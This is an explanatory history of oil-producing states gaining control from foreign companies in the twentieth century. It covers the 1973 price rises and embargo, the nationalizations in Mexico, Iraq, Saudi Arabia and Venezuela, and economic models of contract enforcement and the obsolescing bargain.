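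| August 1973 | Second Geneva agreement | $3.07 | 55% | $1.80 |
| October 1973 | Gulf exporters set the price | $5.11 | 55% | $3.04 |
| January 1974 | Gulf exporters set the price | $11.65 | 55% | $7.00 |

The figures from 1960 to August 1973 are Tamboezer's, and the others come from applying his method to the posted prices of the time. They cover oil the companies still owned.

Almost none of the increase in the government take after 1971 came from a higher tax rate. With the rate at 55 percent and the royalty at an eighth, every extra dollar on the posted price gave the government about 61 cents, so whoever set the posted price set most of the government's income. The companies had cut the take in 1959 and 1960 by lowering the posted price. The governments now set the price themselves, and raised the take by nearly $4.00 in a single decision.

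### The embargo and how the companies shared out the oil

The price increases and the Arab oil embargo began in the same week, but different groups of countries decided on them, for different purposes. Iran, which is not an Arab country, took part in the price decision of October 16 but not in the embargo. On October 17 Arab oil ministers agreed to cut production and to punish states that supported Israel. Over the next few days, Arab governments stopped exports to the United States and the Netherlands. Venezuela, Nigeria and Iran, all members of OPEC, continued to sell to both.

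The cuts made the December price increase easier. By early November the Arab producers had announced a reduction of 25 percent from September's output, and anxious buyers were offering far more than the official price. But the price did not depend on the embargo. The posted price stayed at $11.65 after most Arab states lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974.

Arab governments could forbid companies to ship Arab oil to Rotterdam, but they could not control where the companies sent oil from other countries. The companies sent Arab oil to permitted destinations and other oil to the Netherlands. Sampson reports that they tripled Nigerian deliveries to the country and doubled Iranian ones, so its supply fell no more than the average importer's. Robert Stobaugh, a Harvard professor who analyzed the shipments, concluded that the companies had obeyed the letter of the embargo but "frustrated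 the intent."

This explains why BP and Shell could refuse Prime Minister Heath's demand to put British customers first. Sharing the shortage protected the Netherlands, but it also prevented governments from securing extra oil by owning shares in a company. The exporters had reduced total supply but did not yet control which countries went short.

### Why the exporters won

Libya negotiated alone, and OPEC had already existed for ten years, so OPEC's unity does not explain the first victory well. Unity mattered more at Tehran. The six Gulf governments controlled most of the oil that companies could have used to replace any one member's exports, and this time no member offered to supply it. The governments' confidence came partly from Libya's success. Palmer, the American ambassador in Tripoli, argued in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Libya to the Department of State*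 (1970) that OPEC's members had doubted their own strength until Libya showed them that restricting supply worked. He added that many of their officials were too new to the business to have witnessed Mossadegh's failure, which most senior oil executives remembered well.

The loss of spare capacity in the United States explains more about 1973 than about 1970, when Libya won even though Texas was still holding some oil back. During the 1967 war, Arab exporters briefly embargoed the United States, Britain and West Germany, but American wells could still produce more in an emergency. State regulators in Texas removed the last significant limits on output in 1972. By mid-1973 the United States was importing 35 percent of its oil and had no spare capacity to help its allies.

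In 1970 the companies were short of oil near Europe and of tankers to bring it from farther away. Palmer estimated that the closure of Tapline and Libya's production limits had removed a million barrels a day of nearby oil, just as demand was growing faster than projected. Libya could afford to wait because it had saved much of its earlier income. This combination fits the timing better than any other explanation, and it helps explain why the same threats had achieved so little in the 1960s, when oil and tankers were plentiful.

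Even so, the shortage did not force the companies to accept Libya's terms. In September 1970 the heads of Shell and BP told the British foreign secretary, Alec Douglas-Home, that they could supply 85 to 90 percent of Europe's needs for at least six months without Libyan oil. They wanted to hold out even if it meant losing their concessions. Douglas-Home consulted other European governments and found them unwilling to risk an interruption. The companies also feared that European buyers would purchase nationalized oil directly from Libya, which would have made a boycott like the one in 1951 impossible.

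Washington gave the companies little more help. Just before the Tehran talks broke down, the State Department told them that it could not judge whether their offers were reasonable and that the decision to break off negotiations was theirs. GAO concluded that nobody could reliably show that a better-informed department would have changed the result. Stronger support might have delayed a settlement in 1970, but by 1973 it would have had to include a way to replace the oil.

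The companies' own incentives weakened them as much as their governments' caution did. Exxon had refused to sell Hammer cheap oil when only Occidental was in danger. Some oilmen suspected that Socal and Texaco did not mind higher prices in Libya, because they would hurt the independents undercutting them elsewhere.

Above all, the companies could pass the increases on to their customers. In January 1971, Under Secretary of State Irwin reported being told in Iran that the companies' recent price rises already more than covered the increase Iran wanted (*Telegram From the Under Secretary of State (Irwin)*). According to First National City Bank, the majors' payments to governments in the Eastern Hemisphere rose from 87 cents a barrel in 1970 to $1.26 in 1971, while their own profit stayed at 34 cents. Their profit fell to 28 cents in 1972, so they did bear some of the cost. But they had far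 more to lose from a shutdown or nationalization than from a tax that their customers would mostly pay.

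## How states took over the oil industry, and what followed

The companies had accepted higher taxes partly to keep their concessions, but they had lost most of them by 1980. States took them over in three ways. Mexico and Iraq seized the companies' property by decree and argued about payment afterwards. Saudi Arabia bought a share of its concession and increased that share in steps. Venezuela passed a nationalization law and negotiated compensation and future contracts with the companies. These methods overlapped, since no company could keep its concession by refusing to sell.

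### Mexico, 1938

Mexico's seizure grew out of a labor dispute. In November 1936 the oil workers' union demanded raises worth $8.3 million and control over almost all hiring. A government commission decided the companies could afford $7.3 million, and the Supreme Court upheld an award of that size in March 1938. The companies said they could not comply. Workers began to seize loading terminals and shut down pipelines, and on March 18 President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated the industry.

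*The Empire Struck Back*, an economic history of the seizure, argues that the American companies took this risk because they had little to lose. Salt water was seeping into their aging fields, and the most promising field, Poza Rica, belonged to Mexican Eagle, which Shell controlled. The industry as a whole reported profits of only $3.7 million for 1936, though the government put the figure at $15.4 million. The American companies also wanted to discourage unions and governments in other countries.

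Britain boycotted Mexican oil, and Mexican Eagle sued buyers elsewhere. An American court dismissed its case because Mexico, as a sovereign state, was immune from suit. Belgian and Dutch courts ruled similarly, and a French appeals court made the company pay damages to distributors whose oil it had blocked for ten months. Mexico's exports still fell by half, and Nazi Germany became its main customer, according to the State Department's *Mexican Expropriation of Foreign Oil, 1938*. The new state company, Pemex, increasingly sold its oil at home, where demand was growing quickly.

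Silver purchases gave the US government a stronger weapon than the boycott. In 1936 silver had provided 24 percent of the Mexican government's revenue, twice as much as oil taxes, and the US Treasury was a major buyer. After the seizure, Secretary of State Cordell Hull persuaded the Treasury to suspend its purchases and lower the price it supported. According to the State Department's history, opposition within the government soon made Hull back down. *The Empire Struck Back* gives more weight to bills in Congress that would have permanently ended silver purchases, which Hull kept from passing but used as pressure.

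Both accounts agree that Washington pushed the two sides into a settlement during the war. In 1942 Mexico agreed to pay several American firms about $29 million. Mexican Eagle held out and did much better, because Mexico needed American loans to expand production and Washington withheld them until Britain had a deal. Mexico paid the company $132.8 million between 1948 and 1962. Allowing for interest and inflation, *The Empire Struck Back* values this at $43.6 million in 1938, or 3.6 times Mexican Eagle's stock market value in 1936. That comparison may exaggerate the company's gain, because the company did not reach its agreement with the government to develop federal land at Poza Rica until 1937.

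Mexico gained less from the takeover than it had hoped. Excluding taxes on fuel sales, the government's real income from oil was higher than before the takeover in only one of the first eight years. By 1944, inflation had left oil workers with about the same real pay as in 1937.

### Iraq, 1972

Iraq took its oil back in two stages. In 1961 it canceled 99.5 percent of the Iraq Petroleum Company's concession area, leaving the company only the land where it was already producing. The government later gave the rest to a new state company. Soviet agencies agreed in 1969 to help develop that land on credit, which Iraq would repay in oil, according to Fujisawa's study of Russian and East German archives, *The Soviet Union, the CMEA, and the Nationalization of the Iraq Petroleum Company*. The large North Rumaila field began producing with Soviet help in April 1972.

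By then the foreign owners had cut production in the north. The Tehran and Tripoli agreements had made oil from Mediterranean ports more expensive than oil from the Persian Gulf, and northern Iraqi oil went through the Mediterranean ports. Iraq wanted the old output restored. On June 1, after months of failed talks, it nationalized the company's northern fields around Kirkuk but left its affiliates in Basra and Mosul alone.

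The companies planned to stop anyone in the West from buying the oil. Katz, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for International Resources and Food Policy* (1972), estimated that Iraq could lose $40 million for each month without sales. He advised the US government to support a boycott, even though he thought the companies had partly brought the seizure on themselves. He feared that if Iraq succeeded, Saudi Arabia and its neighbors would demand much more in their own negotiations.

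The boycott failed within months. According to the CIA's *Iraq* (1973), the country's output in the second half of 1972 was only about 4 percent lower than in the first half. The government itself exported an average of 661,000 barrels a day during those six months. By March 1973 Iraq was producing 2 million barrels a day, more than ever before.

The Compagnie Française des Pétroles, which owned nearly a quarter of the Iraq Petroleum Company, made the greatest difference by agreeing to take 23 percent of the oil for ten years. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, had visited Paris shortly before the seizure and again afterwards. Time's *Iraq* (1972) reports that Italy's ENI, which had not wanted to be the first buyer, signed up for at least 20 million tons. In 1951 Iran had found no large Western company willing to make such a deal.

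The other owners also had interests to protect, because they still produced oil around Basra and were negotiating with Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states over far larger concessions. In October 1972, *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Irwin to President Nixon* reported that the companies wanted to keep the Iraqi dispute quiet and would continue to hold off suing buyers of the nationalized oil. By contrast, buyers of Iranian oil in 1951 had risked losing their cargoes in court.

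Soviet support made nationalization somewhat less risky for Iraq. Katz saw no reason to believe that Moscow had encouraged the seizure, but Fujisawa found that the Soviet leadership had decided in March 1971 to tell Iraq it supported nationalization. But the Soviet bloc was slow to buy the oil. In July 1972 the Soviet prime minister proposed a joint purchasing organization, and by April 1973 the bloc's members had agreed only on an office for exchanging information. The CIA expected the bloc to take 194,000 barrels a day in 1973, about a seventh of what the Iraqi government's fields were producing that March.

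OPEC's help mattered less. Arab oil exporters promised $130 million in aid and delivered about $75 million, all in short-term loans. Katz doubted that Saudi Arabia, Iran or Nigeria would hold back production for Iraq's sake. But unlike in 1951, there was little spare oil elsewhere to replace a boycotted country's exports, so Western refiners had good reason to take Kirkuk oil whatever its legal status.

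Iraq and the companies settled on February 28, 1973. The companies were to receive 15 million tons of oil, worth $300 million to $350 million, for everything Iraq had taken since 1961. They owed Iraq about $350 million in back taxes and other claims, so the two sums nearly canceled out. They also gave up their holdings around Mosul. *Memorandum From the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Eliot)* (1973) reports that the European owners accepted these terms to protect their access to Iraqi oil, although the American partners were not fully satisfied. Eliot expected the companies to have trouble explaining the deal to the Shah of Iran and to Yamani, the Saudi oil minister, who had both seen Iraq as a test of whether the companies treated their friends better than their enemies.

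Iraq also used its new buyers to loosen its ties to Moscow. By September 1973 it had refused a Soviet request for more oil that year and suggested reducing deliveries in 1974.

### Saudi Arabia, 1973 to 1980

Yamani proposed participation as an alternative to seizure and negotiated it on behalf of several Gulf states. The companies accepted a 20 percent state share in principle in March 1972. Three months later, talks on implementing it had made no progress, according to the State Department's *Intelligence Note Prepared in the Bureau of Intelligence and Research*. Iraq's seizure strengthened Yamani's position, because he could not settle for much less than Iraq had taken.

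The two sides agreed on the outlines in October and signed a general agreement on December 20. Saudi Arabia acquired 25 percent of Aramco on January 1, 1973, and raised its share to 60 percent in 1974, long before the original plan would have allowed it 51 percent. Saudi Arabia bought the rest in 1980, retroactive to 1976 for financial purposes, according to Saudi Aramco's *1980s*.

Aramco's daily work changed much less than its ownership. Staats (1978), in *Critical Factors Affecting Saudi Arabia's Oil Decisions*, a GAO report to Congress, found that the Saudi government already set production levels and prices. Aramco would continue to explore, drill and run the fields for a fee, and its American owners' access to oil would depend on how well they performed. In 1977 those owners still took about 94 percent of production, while the Saudi state oil company sold the other 6 percent.

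The four American companies together earned $810 million from Aramco that year, or about 27 cents a barrel. That was not far below the 34 cents the seven majors had averaged across the Eastern Hemisphere in 1970, before the takeovers. The two figures cover different groups of companies and ignore inflation, but they suggest why the owners gave up their shares with little resistance. Taxes had already taken most of the profit from ownership, and the companies valued a steady supply of crude for their refineries.

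### Venezuela, 1976

Venezuelan governments gave the companies much more warning. They stopped granting new concessions in the late 1950s, and the existing ones were due to begin expiring in 1983. President Carlos Andrés Pérez announced in April 1974 that he would nationalize foreign investments. State Department records show that American officials intended to recognize his right to do so but ask for "prompt, adequate, and effective compensation."

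Venezuela's Congress passed the nationalization law in August 1975, and it took effect on January 1, 1976. President Pérez proclaimed the nationalization at the site of the country's first commercial well, drilled in 1914. The political scientist Martz describes the takeover as moderate, centered on compensation and future association with foreign companies. The possibility of such associations caused months of bitter debate because critics thought they would let the companies back in.

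Venezuela paid the companies about $1 billion, close to the book value of their assets. The new state company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), kept the largest foreign companies' local organizations as separate subsidiaries, with much of their Venezuelan staff. It also signed contracts with the former owners for technical help and oil sales.

Other exporters combined these methods or found their own.

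| State | How it took control | What the companies kept |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Seized Mobil's and Exxon's refining and distribution in 1967, and 51 percent of French companies' oil interests in 1971 | Minority shares for the French companies |
| Libya | Seized BP's concession in 1971, bought half of ENI's in 1972 and took 51 percent of most others in 1973 | Minority shares for companies that accepted the terms |
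| Iran | Replaced the consortium's 1954 agreement in 1973, and the national oil company took over operations | A twenty-year right to buy oil |
| Kuwait | Took 60 percent of the Kuwait Oil Company in 1974 and the rest in 1975 | Contracts to buy oil |

### What was a concession worth?

Companies and host states disagreed about what a state had to pay for. Net book value is what a company originally spent on its wells, pipelines and buildings, minus the depreciation in its accounts. Market value also includes the profits the company expected to earn until its concession ended.

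Suppose a company spent $100 million on a field and has written off $70 million of it, leaving a net book value of $30 million. The field earns the company $40 million a year after tax, and the concession has 25 years left. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the future profits are worth about $363 million today, or about twelve times the book value.

The companies argued that they had taken the early risks in return for those future profits, and that a state that canceled the profits was breaking a contract. Many host governments replied that the oil had always belonged to the nation, so they owed money only for the equipment used to extract it. A state could also reduce the market value before it bought. If a tax increase cut the profit in the example to $5 million a year, the same calculation would give only about $45 million.

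The participation agreement of 1972 was a compromise. Resources for the Future reports that it based compensation on book values but gave the companies more than net book value. Libya rejected this formula. In the same month as the Gulf settlement, Irwin reported that ENI had accepted net book value for half of its Libyan concession, and that Libya was demanding the same terms from Bunker Hunt, a small American company. The majors were likely to support Hunt because they feared that a Libyan success would destroy the more generous agreement in the Gulf.

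In 1962, United Nations General Assembly resolution 1803, on permanent sovereignty over natural resources, recognized a state's right to nationalize but required "appropriate compensation" in accordance with international law. Importing and exporting countries could both support that wording because they understood "appropriate" differently.

Developing countries won stronger language in 1974. UN General Assembly Resolutions 3201 and 3202 called the right to nationalize an expression of the state's "full permanent sovereignty" and opposed any coercion to stop states from using it, as Rodriguez-Padilla recounts in *Sovereignty Over Petroleum Resources* (1991). In December the Assembly adopted the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which left disputes over compensation to the nationalizing state's own courts unless the parties agreed otherwise. The United States, Britain and four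 other industrial countries voted against it.

UN General Assembly resolutions are not normally binding. But in 1977 an arbitrator who ruled for Texaco and Socal against Libya accepted the 1962 resolution as a statement of existing law, because countries of every kind had supported it. He gave the 1974 charter little weight because most industrial countries had not supported it.

In practice, as in Mexico and Iraq, compensation depended more on what each side needed from the other.

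### Contracts after the concession

Many states could not explore for oil alone, or did not want to lose money on dry wells. They needed contracts that brought in foreign companies without giving them ownership of the oil. Oil & Gas Journal's *International Petroleum Agreements-1* (2009) describes three alternatives to the old concession.

The first was ENI's joint venture with Iran in 1957. Iran owned half of any commercial discovery and so received half the profit. It also taxed ENI's half at 50 percent, which brought its total share to 75 percent.

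Under a *risk service contract*, the foreign company pays for exploration and loses that money if it finds nothing. If it finds oil, the state owns all of it and repays the company, usually by letting it buy part of the output at a discount. A French state company signed such contracts with Iran in 1966 and with Iraq soon afterwards. According to Country Studies, when the Iraqi fields began producing in 1976, Iraq's national company took over their operation and delivered oil to the French.

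Indonesia introduced the *production-sharing contract* in 1966. The company first keeps enough oil to cover its costs, and then the company and the state divide the rest. In Indonesia's first contracts, the state received 65 percent of this remainder and the company 35 percent. If covering costs takes 40 of every 100 barrels, the state gets 39 and the company gets 21 in addition to the 40.

At $10 a barrel, the state's 39 barrels are worth $390. Under the concession terms agreed at Tehran in 1971, a royalty of one-eighth and a 55 percent tax, the state would receive about $386 from the same 100 barrels. Rodriguez-Padilla regards the choice between these contracts as mainly political, since a state can set the terms of either to collect the same amount.

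Control over operations was supposed to be the important difference. Indonesia's contract made the state responsible for management, which alarmed many companies because they were risking their own money. In practice, the companies kept managing the work.

Concessions never disappeared. Of 106 developing countries with oil laws or contracts in 1987, 52 offered production sharing for new exploration, 39 offered concessions and 7 offered risk service contracts. Only 6 developed their oil directly, but they produced more than half of the group's output.

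### What the companies lost and kept

By 1979 the producing countries' state companies held the rights to 55 percent of crude oil, according to figures that Rodriguez-Padilla cites. Their share slipped to 52 percent by 1987. The majors' share kept falling, from 25 to 19 percent, but that of smaller multinationals recovered from 20 to 29 percent, partly because falling prices made host governments more eager for investment.

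Developing countries created 38 state oil companies after 1970. Most still had to work with foreign firms because they lacked capital, technology or experience. The majors also kept their refineries and filling stations in the importing countries, which gave them a choice of suppliers when oil became plentiful. In January 1987 Aramco's four former owners turned down a Saudi offer of fixed volumes at fixed prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aramco agreed to buy Saudi crude at fixed prices* (1987).

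### Did state companies produce less efficiently?

*Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of "News"* (Çakır Melek, 2014) compares oil output per worker in four countries before and after a state takeover. Each country's figure is divided by the American figure for the same year, then scaled so that the takeover year equals 100. The table shows averages for the five years before the takeover and the five years after it.

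| Country | Takeover year used | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 1967 | 37.8 | 26.6 | −30% |
| Colombia | 1974 | 194.4 | 77.5 | −60% |
| Peru | 1985 | 158.5 | 74.5 | −53% |
| Venezuela | 1975 | 130.9 | 86.4 | −34% |

The declines are large, but four cases are too few to show the usual effect of a takeover, and none of these countries is in the Persian Gulf. Algeria's averages are far below 100 both before and after the takeover, so its takeover year must have been exceptional. American oil companies also cut many jobs in the 1980s, which raised their output per worker and made Peru look worse by comparison.

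After the takeovers, employment of local workers grew quickly in both Algeria and Venezuela, but output did not keep pace. Çakır Melek attributes this to the loss of skilled foreigners. Foreigners held 98 percent of the managerial and engineering jobs in Algeria's oil industry in 1962, but 28 percent by 1971.

She also built an economic model of Venezuela's oil industry in which companies know that nationalization is coming. They explore less, pump more from existing wells and let staff go, so output per worker rises at first and then collapses. The model reproduces 80 percent of the actual pattern between 1961 and 1980, and implies that nationalization cut the industry's profits over those years by 65 percent. It also implies that a sudden takeover would have cost Venezuela more at first but less in the long run, because the companies would have had no time to run the industry down.

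Output per worker is a poor measure of success for an oil company with duties besides producing oil. In the 1970s the Saudi government told Aramco to build a $16 billion system for collecting natural gas and to bring electricity to the Eastern Province. Workers on such projects may help the country without producing any oil. The government also capped output at 8.5 million barrels a day when Aramco could sustain about 10.5 million. The cap lowered output per worker, but it could also support the price and save reserves for later.

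This objection does not justify every extra job. In Çakır Melek's model, political favoritism in hiring harms productivity considerably but has less effect on profits.

### Aramco and PDVSA

Aramco kept expanding throughout its change of ownership. Its workforce grew from 10,000 in 1971 to 25,000 in 1977, and it invested $5.5 billion in 1977 alone. The American owners had a reason to keep investing, because good performance earned them fees and access to oil. In 1980 the company began a training program that soon focused on Saudi employees, so they could gradually take over senior jobs. Saudi output fell by about two thirds between 1980 and 1985, but mainly because the government held back oil to support the world price.

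Venezuela's oil industry was declining long before the state took it over. Exploration and employment had both been shrinking since 1957. PDVSA, the state oil company, hired more workers and found more reserves, but production did not rise in the company's first years. OPEC quotas explain part of the industry's weakness in the 1980s, but not the drop in output per worker that began around 1970.

Geology also favored Aramco. In 1977 it produced 9.2 million barrels a day from fewer than 800 wells, while the United States needed about 500,000 wells to produce 9.9 million. Venezuela's fields were older, and much of its remaining oil was heavy and expensive to extract. Even a less capable company could have made money in Saudi Arabia.

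In the 1990s, PDVSA invited foreign companies back under service contracts for its older fields and joint projects for heavy oil. With their help, Venezuela was again producing more than 3 million barrels a day by the late 1990s, though still less than at its peak in 1970.

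## Why bargaining power moved to the host states

When Iran nationalized its oil in 1951, it could hardly sell any. Iraq nationalized its northern fields in 1972 and within a year was producing more oil than ever. In both countries the companies had invested decades earlier. The best-known theory of such disputes starts from that investment, and it better explains why host governments wanted new terms than why so many of them got them in the 1970s.

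### The obsolescing bargain

In his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, the economist Raymond Vernon argued that a foreign investor is strongest before it invests and weakens afterwards. He called this the *obsolescing bargain*. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, by Eden, Lenway and Schuler, traces how it unfolds.

Before exploration, nobody knows whether a territory contains oil. The government cannot look for it alone, and the company can invest in another country instead, so the company gets generous terms. Suppose it explores in five countries, spending $100 million in each, and finds oil in only one. The oil is worth $700 million after the cost of pumping it. The company has spent $500 million on exploration, so it can pay at most $200 million in tax without losing money overall.

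The government of the lucky country, by contrast, sees a company that spent $100 million on its territory and is about to collect $700 million. The company cannot take its wells and pipelines away, and leaving would not recover the money it spent on exploration. It would therefore rather keep pumping than leave, even if the tax rose to $600 million.

The company's bargaining position weakens over time. Local people learn the business, and local firms may become able to replace the company. The government needs the company less and resents the profits it sends abroad, especially if the field has turned out much richer than expected. The government then demands new terms, ranging from a higher tax to full state ownership.

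*Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015) describes this as a *hold-up problem*, in which one side has to invest first and the other can change the terms afterwards. In the paper's model, a host country at first gains by letting the company keep more of the rent, because the company then develops more oil. Beyond a certain share, the country loses more than it gains. That share falls as the country develops, so terms that suited both sides when they signed will later look too generous to the host. The company can foresee this, which gives it a reason to meddle in the host's politics.

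The theory fits the shift of power in oil towards host states, but not its timing. Venezuela's first commercial well was 62 years old when the state took over the industry, while Libya had become a major exporter only in the 1960s. If each bargain had aged at its own pace, the takeovers would have been spread over many decades, but most of them happened within a single decade.

### When a government keeps its contract

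*The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement*, a working paper by Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026), models the conditions under which a government keeps a contract it could break. It extends a 1994 model by Thomas and Worrall.

Each year the company invests, sells the oil and pays the agreed tax. The government can accept the tax or try to take all of the revenue. If it tries, somebody upholds the contract with probability *e*, and the government gets only the agreed tax. Otherwise the seizure succeeds. In either case the company leaves for good. The government therefore keeps the contract if

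δV ≥ (1 − e)(r − T)

Here *r* is this year's revenue and *T* is the agreed tax, so the government would gain *r* − *T* from a successful seizure. *V* is the value of the contract to the government from next year onward. The discount factor δ measures how much the government cares about the future. If δ is 0.8, a dollar next year is worth 80 cents today. Enforcement, which has probability *e*, can come from the host country's own courts or from a foreign power.

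Suppose the company invests 1 each year and sells the oil for 2, which leaves a surplus of 1 to divide. If the tax is the same every year and δ is 0.8, then *V* is T + 0.8T + 0.64T and so on, which adds up to 5T. The left side of the condition is therefore 4T:

4T ≥ (1 − e)(2 − T)

With no enforcement (*e* = 0), the company must give the government at least 40 percent of the surplus in tax to make the contract worth keeping. If *e* is 0.8, the lowest safe tax is about 10 percent, so the company can keep about 90 percent of the surplus instead of 60 percent, even though nobody has used force. The 1953 coup in Iran could therefore have been valuable to companies in other countries if it convinced their hosts that *e* was high.

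Oil companies had protection besides their home governments. Paltseva and colleagues assume that a government can sell seized oil at the full price and that it earns nothing once the company has gone. Each of the last three rows of the table changes one of those assumptions.

| Situation | Lowest safe tax | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement (e = 0) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Strong enforcement (e = 0.8) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
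| No enforcement, and the government values next year's dollar at 50 cents | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| No enforcement, but seized oil sells for half price | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| No enforcement, and the state could later earn 0.3 a year alone | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| No enforcement, and the state could later earn 0.6 a year alone | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Like enforcement, a boycott reduces what a government can gain from a seizure. Local learning increases that gain. Once the state could earn 0.75 a year by itself, the lowest safe tax would reach 1.00, and no contract could both satisfy the government and leave the company a profit.

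The condition also helps explain when contracts came under pressure. A company's investment may have been at risk for decades, but the government had a reason to respect the contract as long as enforcement was likely or seized oil was hard to sell. When either changed, old and new contracts came under pressure at the same time.

### Why a company would delay production

A company without protection could offer a tax of 0.40 from the first year. It can do better by starting small, paying nothing at first and promising higher taxes later, which economists call *backloading*. A small operation gives the government little to seize, and a government that breaks the contract early loses all the promised taxes.

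With the same numbers as before, the model gives the following value of production in each year.

| Year | No enforcement (e = 0) | Strong enforcement (e = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| 4 and later | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Without enforcement, the company reaches full production only in the fourth year and pays no tax in the first three. At the start, the contract is worth about 3.61 to the company, compared with 3.00 if it had invested fully and paid 0.40 every year. The government gets 1.05 instead of 2.00. Together they lose about 0.34, because oil that would have been worth producing comes out late.

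A host government's share may grow over the years because the government has broken its promise, as in Vernon's obsolescing bargain, or because the company planned to pay more later. A growing share therefore does not by itself show that the bargain has obsolesced.

### The decline of foreign enforcement

To test the model, Paltseva and colleagues needed a moment when enforcement weakened for some companies but not others. They chose the late 1960s, when the United States, Britain and France began to intervene abroad less often. A statistical test for a break in the data dated the change to 1967. The three countries' military interventions fell from about 2.4 a year to 1, and seizures of foreign companies in all industries then rose from around 15 a year to 40.

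The Vietnam War had turned many Americans against military intervention. Britain planned to withdraw from its bases east of Suez, including those in the Persian Gulf, by 1971. Decolonization had also made it harder to justify sending troops to protect a company. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 brought no military response, even though it hurt the importing countries far more than Iran's nationalization had.

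The researchers used data from Rystad Energy, a consulting firm, on 7,450 oil and gas fields that began producing between 1960 and 1999. They measured the strength of each country's institutions by how far other bodies, such as a parliament, constrained the head of government between 1950 and 1975. By that measure, institutions were strong in 20 of the 75 countries and weak in the other 55. All 144 companies in the sample worked in both kinds of country.

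Oil fields took an average of about 14 years to produce 66 percent of their first 35 years' output in countries with strong institutions, and 16 years in countries with weak ones. The study examined whether this gap grew after enforcement declined, and whether it grew more for American, British and French companies than for those based in other industrial countries.

The next table covers fields that started producing between 1960 and 1980. The first two rows show how much longer delays in weakly governed countries became after 1970, relative to countries with strong institutions. The third row gives the estimated difference between the two groups of companies after accounting for anything that affected a whole country or company in a given period. Standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate, are in parentheses.

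| Companies | Added years to reach 66 percent of output | Added years before the first tax payment |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French | 4.0 (0.7) | 5.0 (1.3) |
| Other industrial countries | 0.5 (1.8) | 3.1 (1.8) |
| Difference in the stricter comparison | 2.0 (0.8) | 2.7 (2.6) |

Paltseva and colleagues put the delay in production at about three years. In the stricter comparison, about two of those years were due to the special position of American, British and French companies. That comparison shows no detectable difference in tax payments between these companies and the others, so the delay in taxes may have had a cause that affected them all.

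The evidence from before 1967 supports the theory more directly. Companies from outside the three powers were already delaying production in weakly governed countries. They could never count on a great power's navy, and they behaved as the model predicts for *e* close to zero. After 1970 the American, British and French companies started to do the same.

The governments' share of the rent also rose, by about 20 percentage points relative to countries with strong institutions. Better terms in new contracts were only part of the reason. Under contracts signed before 1967, the host's share still rose after 1970 if the company was American, British or French, and rose much less for other companies.

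The cost of the delays to the host countries is uncertain. In January 2026 Paltseva and colleagues put the lost revenue at more than $1 billion per country each year, assuming an oil price of $75 a barrel and an interest rate of 10 percent. In a version dated March, they cut the figure to $250 million. They still concluded that the governments' larger share made up for most of the loss.

Enforcement became stronger in three Gulf states after Iran's 1979 revolution. American troops arrived in Oman in 1980, the United Arab Emirates in 1982 and Qatar in 1994, with each government's consent. Fields that started producing just after the troops arrived reached 66 percent of their output sooner than those that started just before, and the governments took a smaller share. But this evidence comes from only three countries, and falling oil prices in the 1980s may also have reduced what governments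 could demand.

### What else could explain the delays

The obvious alternative explanation is the oil price, which quadrupled within months of October 1973. Paltseva and colleagues reply that a high price should have affected all companies in a weakly governed country, but only one group changed its behavior. Their argument depends heavily on the stricter comparison, because the estimate for the other companies alone is so imprecise that it is consistent with anything from a three-year acceleration to a four-year delay.

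General uncertainty about the new order in the oil industry should also have affected everyone and then faded, but the delays continued for fields that started production much later. The researchers found no sign that companies had moved their money to new discoveries in the North Sea and Alaska, because spending also rose in countries with weak institutions. Companies also did not switch to production-sharing contracts in a way that could explain the result.

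Other changes should have made companies produce faster. Higher interest rates give an owner more reason to sell oil now and bank the money. A government has less to gain from a seizure if it can already take most of the profit or if it expects bribes from the company for years to come. If these forces were at work, the study would understate the effect of weaker enforcement.

Government output limits could also look like backloading, since a field that opened in 1975 might have produced slowly on government orders. The stricter comparison accounts for limits that applied equally to every company in a country, but not for any that restricted American and British companies more than others.

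A harder problem for the study is that the majors lost the power to boycott at about the same time as they lost military protection. They had kept Iranian oil off the market in 1951 but could not do the same with Iraqi oil in 1972. Nearly all the majors were American or British, so both losses would have hit the same companies, and the study cannot easily separate their effects.

The timing is consistent with this explanation. Military interventions fell in 1967, but the delays did not jump until 1971. By then Libya had shown that companies would give in, and the Tehran and Tripoli agreements were reached that year. Paltseva and colleagues point out that seizures had doubled in 1970, and companies may have needed that evidence to recognize the new risk. Their study provides strong evidence that companies from the three powers lost some protection that others had never had, but it is still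 unclear how much of that protection was military.

### High prices and leaders with few constraints

Oil prices may still explain why a government seized the oil in a particular year. In the worked example, suppose revenue doubles from 2 to 4 for a single year while the tax stays at 0.40. With no enforcement, the government can gain 3.60 by seizing the oil, while its future taxes are worth only 1.60, so it now benefits from breaking a contract it would have kept the year before.

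The government could instead raise the tax to 2.40 for that year. This tax and the future taxes would bring the government 4.00, as much as a seizure, and the company would still make its usual profit of 0.60. Since state ownership often reduces output, economists have had to explain why governments seize oil companies when they could tax them.

Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) argue in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* that no outsider can enforce a government's promise to tax oil companies by an agreed formula. In a summary for VoxEU, they note that the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer. A tax linked to the oil price could leave companies with enough reason to invest and cut costs, but only if the government kept to it. When the price is high enough, the immediate gain from nationalization outweighs the later benefits of an efficient company.

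A study of 73 nationalizations between 1960 and 2002 found that governments were more likely to nationalize when the oil price was above its long-term trend and when few institutions could restrain the head of government. This was also true when the economists compared each country only with itself at other times, so the result is not just a contrast between stable democracies and dictatorships that happen to have oil.

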